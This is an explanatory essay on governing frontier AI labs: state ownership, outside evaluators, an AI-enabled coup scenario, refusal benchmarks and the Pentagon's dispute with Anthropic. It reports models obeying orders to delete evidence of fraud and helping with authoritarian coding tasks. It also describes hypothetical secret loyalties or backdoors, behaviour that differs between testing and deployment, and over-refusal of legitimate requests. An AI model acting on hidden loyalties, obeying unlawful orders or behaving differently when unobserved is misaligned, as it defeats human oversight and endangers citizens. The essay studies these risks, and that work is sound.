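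A supporter of a single project would need to believe that merging the companies reduces the risk, and there are reasons to think it does. Aschenbrenner expected a frantic year in which a lab might see warning signs in its next model while intelligence reports showed China catching up. Separate companies would have to agree to give up some of their lead, and one might refuse, whereas a single project could decide to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar point about safety thresholds. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, and a project without domestic competitors would not need that exception. But China would still be a competitor, and a project founded to beat China might make the same exception for itself.

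Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve much of this without a merger, for example by requiring a central body to approve any much more capable model. They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for at least two developers. The US government can protect its security interests through contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

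A government that can direct several labs already has single-government control, so keeping the labs separate offers less protection than comparing one project with several suggests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it reveals. For example, licensing can give the US government control over labs that remain privately owned. Engineers at competing labs can still catch a secret loyalty in a model if the government lets them examine it and publish what they find.

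One practical advantage of separate labs is that their staff can leave. The blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that what a handful of researchers know separates a leading lab from an average one. Officials could seize the weights and the buildings but still lose the next model if those researchers resigned. With several labs, a researcher who objected to an order could also move to a competitor instead of leaving the field. This gives researchers some power to refuse, but that power will shrink as AI takes over the research.

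### Who should own the labs

Whether the state should own AI companies became a mainstream political question in 2026, and opinion did not divide neatly by party. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act covers every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers, and would make annual payments to all Americans (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). President Trump praised the idea of a "partnership" that would give the public a share in AI's success. Sam Altman had first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* puts OpenAI's offer at 5% of the company. In March Altman had gone further, suggesting that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (quoted in Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government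 Will Nationalize AI*).

Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies and pay nothing for them. Many readers mistook his October column for a call to bail the industry out, partly because France had paid its industrialists heavily when it nationalised their firms in the 1980s. He replied that the issue was sovereignty and that the owners should be grateful to get nothing. He objects that most people cannot see inside the labs and so cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or inflating a financial bubble. He also attacks a bill backed by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman is right that a company should not choose its own threshold, though a threshold for government action does not give companies permission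 to do harm below it.

Ackerman's method fits badly with his aims. He dislikes how deeply AI is already embedded in the security state, yet he wants to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power for national defence. Seizing the companies would not let the public see into the labs either, just as government ownership did not let it see into the Manhattan Project.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the opposite case from the right. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that Sacks blamed the labs' leaders for the public mood. He said Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had damaged public trust by predicting mass unemployment for years, and had begun to take it back too late. Sacks said he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax" on them, but he opposed it because he thought it would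 speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He warned that a government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and that the United States might beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. His warning matches Hadshar and Davidson's point about close ties between project and state, though Sacks was mainly worried about what a government might do to conservatives.

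Thierer, for the R Street Institute, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that under either, officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches those firms pursue. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His proposal is a reasonable answer to people who mainly want to share the money, since a tax on profits raises revenue without giving the president a say in running the companies. It does less for people who want the public to be able to stop a dangerous project.

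In a November article in Lawfare, Wu separates these two aims by asking which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The size of a stake is a poor guide to which aim it serves. The government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel is mostly an investment. It took about a tenth of the company but got no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its single "golden share" in US Steel is almost entirely a form of control, because it gives the president a veto over some plant closures and over moving the headquarters, without a comparable share of the profits.

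Sanders wants the public to have both a share of AI companies' profits and some control over their decisions. He says his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, and Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* explains that it would do this through voting shares and board seats. The discussions with Altman, by contrast, centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as household dividends. The public would then share in the profits but have no obvious way to question or refuse company decisions. It might even have a reason not to object, since stopping a risky but profitable model would reduce everyone's payment.

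Voting shares create a different problem. If the president's appointees cast the votes, the government gains power over the labs, but the public gains no influence beyond what it already has through elections. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* predicts that government directors would use the companies for political ends, and that the companies would use those directors to win rules that keep out competitors. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that even a minority stake is a powerful means of control when political influence comes with it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) answers that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits would depend on ordinary citizens having some say over the shares, for example through a fund whose trustees the president could not dismiss.

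The US government's recent record suggests that it would be reluctant to give up control. It took over a failing bank in 1984 and bought stakes in General Motors and many banks during the financial crisis, but it generally planned to hold such stakes only until the emergency passed, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. By November 2026 it owned stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes "bids for control" and says they have no exit strategy.

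### Outside evaluators in a state project

Two of the labs have recently let in outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that these organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

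These evaluators can see a good deal and tell the public about it, but they cannot stop a training run. They also lack the legal powers of bank examiners, since their access depends on the companies' consent. Competition probably helps them keep that access, because a lab that threw its evaluators out would look worse than a rival that kept them, but a single state project would have no such rival.

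The evaluators might well keep a role in a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that METR could supply members for her proposed board and staff for her proposed internal audit. They could gain power, since the board could refuse to let a model go ahead, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. But they would need security clearances that the government could withdraw, and they would probably lose the freedom to publish. A state would classify a finding that a model could help design a weapon. It would also classify a finding that the model was secretly loyal to the president, which the public would have the strongest claim to know.

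Congress could write some protection into the law by entitling evaluators to take their findings directly to a committee and requiring a public version of each report. The Pentagon's inspector general already works under a similar rule. The defence secretary must send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year, and the public gets them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. Evaluators would also need more job security than inspectors general have, since Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

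## The AI-enabled coup scenario

Every government depends on people obeying it. A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to process files and taxpayers to fund the state, and any of them can refuse. This check on power does not depend on a constitution, so a ruler cannot repeal it. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions. Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same observation in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973).

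The check narrowly worked in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, according to Just Security, and within two and a half hours the Assembly had voted to demand an end to martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. But the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, complied, and the court later removed him too, Newsday reports, for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful.

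Some American civil servants have also resisted orders, while others have complied. Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, resigned in January 2026 after superiors told her to stop investigating an immigration agent who had killed a woman. But Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders* also describes Social Security Administration staff who feared dismissal and kept giving Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to records after a court had forbidden it. Judges depend on civil servants to carry out their orders as much as presidents do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had violated court rulings in 31 lawsuits, in addition to more than 250 violations in individual immigration cases.

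### Replacing the people who could refuse

Established democracies have rarely had coups, partly because a plotter would need many people's help. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power. They identify three risk factors.

One route to a coup is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. A president or general who replaced staff with AI systems that follow his instructions would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate. He could do this openly, because armies and agencies want their equipment to obey the person in charge. The problem would appear only when he gave an illegal order.

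AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A government could unknowingly buy military systems that serve the leaders of the project that built them. Secret loyalties therefore threaten a president as much as they might help one, as in Cotra's description of a state staffed by double agents.

The third is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A few people in a lab or a government might be the only ones with AI far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. Everyone else would have to oppose them with weaker tools, and might not know how capable their AI was. Merging the labs would make it easier for a small group to get this exclusive access.

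Single-government control changes which of these dangers matters most. A government that can inspect and command every lab can more easily stop a lab's chief executive from seizing power. But a president with that authority could openly obtain a loyal AI workforce and decide who else gets the best models.

The scenario also requires physical force. Yoon's plan required troops inside a building, and an AI that can do all the cognitive work of a general still cannot physically occupy one. Until governments have large numbers of robots and drones that can do the work of soldiers and police, a plotter will need armed people, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to speed up the development of such weapons. If that takes decades, the most dramatic version of the coup they describe will not be possible until then.

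Taxpayers and workers could lose leverage sooner. A state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites van Noort's finding that large manufacturing workforces made democracy more likely because they made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI takes over most work, that effect could reverse.

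### Ten officials and ten copies

A government that replaces many officials with one model loses the protection of having many people who might independently refuse an unlawful order. Suppose such an order has to pass through ten officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Now suppose copies of one model do all ten jobs, and the model also has a 20% chance of refusing. If the copies decide alike, the order gets through 80% of the time. With three independently built models, each handling part of the work, the figure falls to 0.8 cubed, or about 51%.

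A single model that refused 90% of unlawful orders would do slightly better than the ten officials. Copying a model spreads its good behaviour as well as its bad, so the case for keeping many humans depends partly on how reliably the model refuses such orders.

The example also overstates how strong a check human officials are, because it assumes they decide independently. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. One early refusal can therefore lead to many more, while early obedience can discourage others from refusing. Leaders can also replace people who refuse. If a leader could replace each refuser once, with someone who also had a 20% chance of refusing, the order would get past all ten desks 66% of the time. Officials are a better check when replacing them takes months.

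Copies of the same model do not always make the same decision. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chief executive ordered AI agents to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime, with ten runs for each model. Grok 4 obeyed in five of its runs and refused in the other five. This inconsistency offers some protection if a leader needs ten copies to all agree, but none if the leader needs only one and can keep asking.

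With several models, a shared blind spot is the greater worry. Suppose half of all unlawful orders are disguised so that no model recognises them, and each model refuses 40% of the rest, so it still refuses 20% overall. Three models would then let through 61% of the orders instead of 51%, and even ten would let through just over half.

### Getting there gradually

A president could also escape these checks without a coup. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture given in October 2025, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) connected AI to the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the American constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to his profile at LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI.) Lawyers usually argue about whom the theory lets the president dismiss. Rozenshtein, who once worked in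 the Justice Department, thinks the real limit on presidential control has always been practical, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

AI could make those orders take effect. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check every memo and draft rule against what he would probably want. This would in effect give the president a position on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic labels. Early in 2025, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a choice between new conditions and resignation. Meta could not have refused this use, because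 it had already published the model's weights.

Rozenshtein describes four other mechanisms, which increase what a president can do:

- AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers that never lapse.
- Automated messaging could drown out critics without censoring them.
- Military AI could act in seconds, inside systems that are both secret and hard to understand, before Congress knew anything about it.
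- Automated enforcement could catch every offence.

The last of these does not require an unlawful order. Legislators have often set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. If AI catches every offender, punishment becomes much harsher than they intended, without any change in the law. Bullock and colleagues give the small example of Tesla's 2022 recall of self-driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers had always been able to overlook this, but regulators could see every instance in the software.

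A defender of the unitary executive might welcome much of this. Officials who quietly block a policy change fail the voters who elected a president to make it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) quotes Max Weber's view that the ideal civil servant carries out an order as if he agreed with it, though the paper itself argues that bureaucracy needs officials with moral judgement. Rozenshtein answers that friction in the bureaucracy may be part of what protects Americans from tyranny. He is probably right, but friction delays lawful reforms as well as abuses, and the officials who cause it are unelected.

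Bullock and colleagues are worried about weak governments too. They borrow the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only where state and society are roughly in balance. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one that grows too weak to keep order or protect rights becomes an "absent Leviathan". AGI could push a country either way. It would make surveillance cheap, and unless someone deliberately built in ways for many people to contribute, very few people would end up making the decisions. But citizens and companies could use AI to hide money, invent identities and swamp agencies with the activity of billions of AI agents.

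This is an argument against the simplest remedy, keeping advanced AI out of government. A tax office without advanced AI might be unable to collect anything from people who had it. Bullock and colleagues instead want governments to combine AI with meaningful human oversight and privacy-protecting technology. They describe the two dangers more clearly than they explain how an official would know which was closer.

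### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) accept that governments will automate and ask how to ensure that illegal orders are still refused. They warn that a government staffed by "AI henchmen" would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that meet them. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that the agent should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If an official told it to reduce benefit fraud, for example, it could not break into people's email to do so.

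Suing the government after it breaks the law is a weak remedy, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state. The threat of prison helps a soldier refuse a plainly illegal order. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI. Older proposals would have had programmers translate laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read statutes and cases and could consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

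The harder problem is who decides what the law is. In February 2025 Trump ordered all executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. An AI that followed those opinions would refuse very little that the president wanted. An AI that relied on its own reading of the constitution would sometimes block an elected government by mistake, and would do so in every office that used it at once. The easiest cases are those in which a court has already ruled. An AI that obeyed the relevant court order would have denied DOGE access to the Social Security records, even if its superiors disagreed.

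Law-following AI would also not prevent lawful abuses, such as enforcing every petty offence. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, since a model may behave lawfully during testing and differently afterwards. A government that commands the labs could also order a version that doesn't refuse illegal orders. The proposal therefore needs someone outside the executive to check which model the government is running.

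In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring Congress's approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Rozenshtein doubts that Congress could pass such limits, because presidents can veto restrictions on their own power and a two-thirds majority to override the veto is hard to imagine. He also expects presidents to read any restrictions narrowly.

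### Do current models refuse?

Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, and other models scored the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro most of them, Grok 4 about half and DeepSeek V3.2 little more than a fifth. GPT-5.4, for example, declined a request for a system to identify protest organisers by facial recognition.

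At the hardest level, Hall gave the models routine programming jobs on software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose, and all five completed almost all of them. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for finding and disrupting dissidents, but such refusals were rare. Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judges, and he did not test human programmers, who might also fix bugs without asking what the fixes are for. Even so, the result is close to the shared blind spot in the example above, and using three companies' models would have added very little protection. Large organisations also tend to divide work into small technical tasks, so a real order might well arrive as a set of similar tasks.

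*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. When users wanted to take power from another party, the models refused 23.6% of the time. The rate rose from 13.8% when the loser would be an individual to 41.3% when it would be a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models. The requests did not specify any means, so a model that helped with them might still refuse an illegal order.

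The same study also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab were roughly twice as high when the user was an AI agent as when the user was a human. This is mildly reassuring about automated government, since orders passed between AI agents in a bureaucracy might meet more resistance than they do in tests with human users.

Tests set in companies have had mixed results. In *I must delete the evidence*, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed the chief executive every time and DeepSeek V3.2 nine times out of ten, while OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* covers normally legal actions, such as editing documents or trading shares, that become illegal because of an investigation or a bankruptcy. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones, but others did much worse.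 Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026) reports that the best of 12 models complied with European AI and data protection rules in only 54% of scenarios, and the worst in 7%.

A government would have more influence over a model than an ordinary user, because it could write the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, the EU, Russia and China with a simple authoritarian system prompt. The prompt greatly increased the models' authoritarian tendencies, and only two models were robust to it. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was.

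Military customers have reasons to want fewer refusals. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested eight models on 322 prompts that violated the laws of war, and most of the models refused over 90% of the prompts. But *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military use, counts a refusal as a failure. That is reasonable when a soldier asks how to treat a detainee lawfully and gets no answer, but developers might train away the good refusals along with the bad ones. *WARBENCH* (2026) found no connection between how often models refused and how well they followed the laws of war when they did engage. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although those scenarios were just as violent as the others.

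A model's refusals can also help people carrying out a coup. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. Yoon's martial law decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. A model that simply obeyed the decree would have refused to help lawmakers organise the vote that ended martial law.

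### Shared access and published rules

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive use. Legislatures and courts are obvious candidates. A congressional committee with a model as good as the executive's could search thousands of agency records for signs of an illegal programme, and a judge with one could test the government's account of what its systems had done. Rozenshtein also proposes restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and giving judges their own technical experts.

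This would give the other branches the means to check the executive, but not a motive to do so. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had ample means and mostly used them to demand more bombs. A committee also needs the agency's records, which the executive can classify. And if the president commands every lab, he can cut off the model that Congress is using to investigate him, unless a lab in another country can supply one. For now, the executive is the branch getting early access to frontier models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release these models.

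Published rules are an easier remedy. Anthropic says that its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says that its models should not erode civic participation. Because these rules are public, Hall could show that the models often broke them. A company can also point to its rules when it refuses a government's request, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the rules for a public chatbot need not apply to a version that a lab builds for the army, and a secret loyalty would not appear in any published document. Published rules would be much more useful if they covered government versions and outsiders could test those versions.

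### Will governments automate slowly?

Many researchers think governments will adopt AI too slowly for this scenario to happen soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations take decades to absorb a major technology, however fast its capabilities improve, and that much of the remaining human work will be controlling AI. If they are right, there will still be people at most of the ten desks, and legislators will have time to write rules.

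Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to transform government, but they give many reasons for delay, including old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and public distrust. In one trial, a tax department used a model to identify fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no procedure for doing so. A US government inventory begun in 2023 listed over 1,000 federal uses of AI, mostly for processing data and supporting human decisions. None involved agents that did varied and complex work on their own.

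A leader who wants to avoid refusals does not have to automate the whole government, so he could act even if adoption is slow overall. He could begin with the offices that make payments, monitor staff or direct drones. A president can also order agencies to adopt AI faster, as DOGE showed. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to displace federal workers "sooner or later", under this administration or another.

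Keeping some humans involved is not enough either. Rozenshtein says that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, 20 people can do work that once required 2,000, so an unlawful order now needs the cooperation of 1% as many people. Most of the pressure to make such cuts will probably come from people who have no interest in a coup. Taxpayers, for example, would like the tax department to act on its fraud warnings, but the inertia that prevents it from doing so might also slow down an unlawful order.

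## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Like soldiers and officials, a company that supplies the government with AI can refuse an order. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The government responded by banning the company from federal work, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic was in a fairly good position to refuse because it was private, had money for lawyers and could sell to other customers.

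### From contract to ban

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time before it objected to them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

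These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a breach.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any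 lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

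Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The State Department, the Treasury and many other agencies soon stopped using Claude. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that hours after the announcements, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's refusal did not cover military operations in general.

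### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Both let him exclude a technology supplier to protect national security if he finds in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
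| **Conduct covered** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| **Where Anthropic sued** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Result by November 2026** | Lin set the designation aside | A panel upheld the designation, 2-1 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713, enacted in 2018. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic also challenged Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to defence contractors.

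In March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocks a government action while a case continues; *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces her reasoning. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts under that designation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory", according to WFMD, though the court had also agreed to hear the case quickly.

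### Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the designation violated section 3252. She set the designation aside and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Much of her reasoning rested on how little evidence the government had. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument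 was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here". In April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. News reports in the court record said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

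She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. She objected to the penalties, which went far beyond ending a contract. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) agreed and criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and berating them on social media.

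### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The definition covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and Katsas noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

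The two courts treated Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models differently. Lin considered the unchangeable version of Claude already on the Pentagon's systems, while Katsas considered the versions that would replace it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that the department could not use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each new model through training.

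Katsas had a point, since a supplier could hide something in a new model, as in the secret loyalty scenario. But any lab could do this, and Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in having announced what it would not allow, and a general can plan around a stated restriction more easily than a hidden one.

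Katsas also cited a dispute over the use of Claude in the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the company's partner Palantir about Claude's role. Michael said this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Lin gave the incident little weight, because the record did not show what concerned the executive and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

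On free speech, Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that it had not caused the exclusion. His argument, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), depends on timing. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's views throughout 2024 and 2025 and still gave it a $200 million contract. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas read Hegseth's angry post as a complaint about a supplier that would not agree to terms.

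The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Katsas had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a product from its own supply chain, and a refused contract term is a plausible reason for that. Lin had to decide whether the government could tell every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic on civilian work, which the refused term explains much less well. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile on motive. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the factors that had increased the risk, so speech seems to have played at least some part.

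Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question. She said the majority's reading of "manipulate" would cover turning a doorknob or pressing a gas pedal (Reason, *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected*, 2026). She argued that the word should be read in light of the terms around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so requires deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

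Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

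### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, relying on the fact that Americans had elected Trump and not Amodei. The argument is serious, because a company's terms of service could keep soldiers from using a weapon they need. If each supplier added its own conditions, the rules of war would also depend on which company won each contract.

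Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that national security should not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing a missile attack could not wait for the company to respond.

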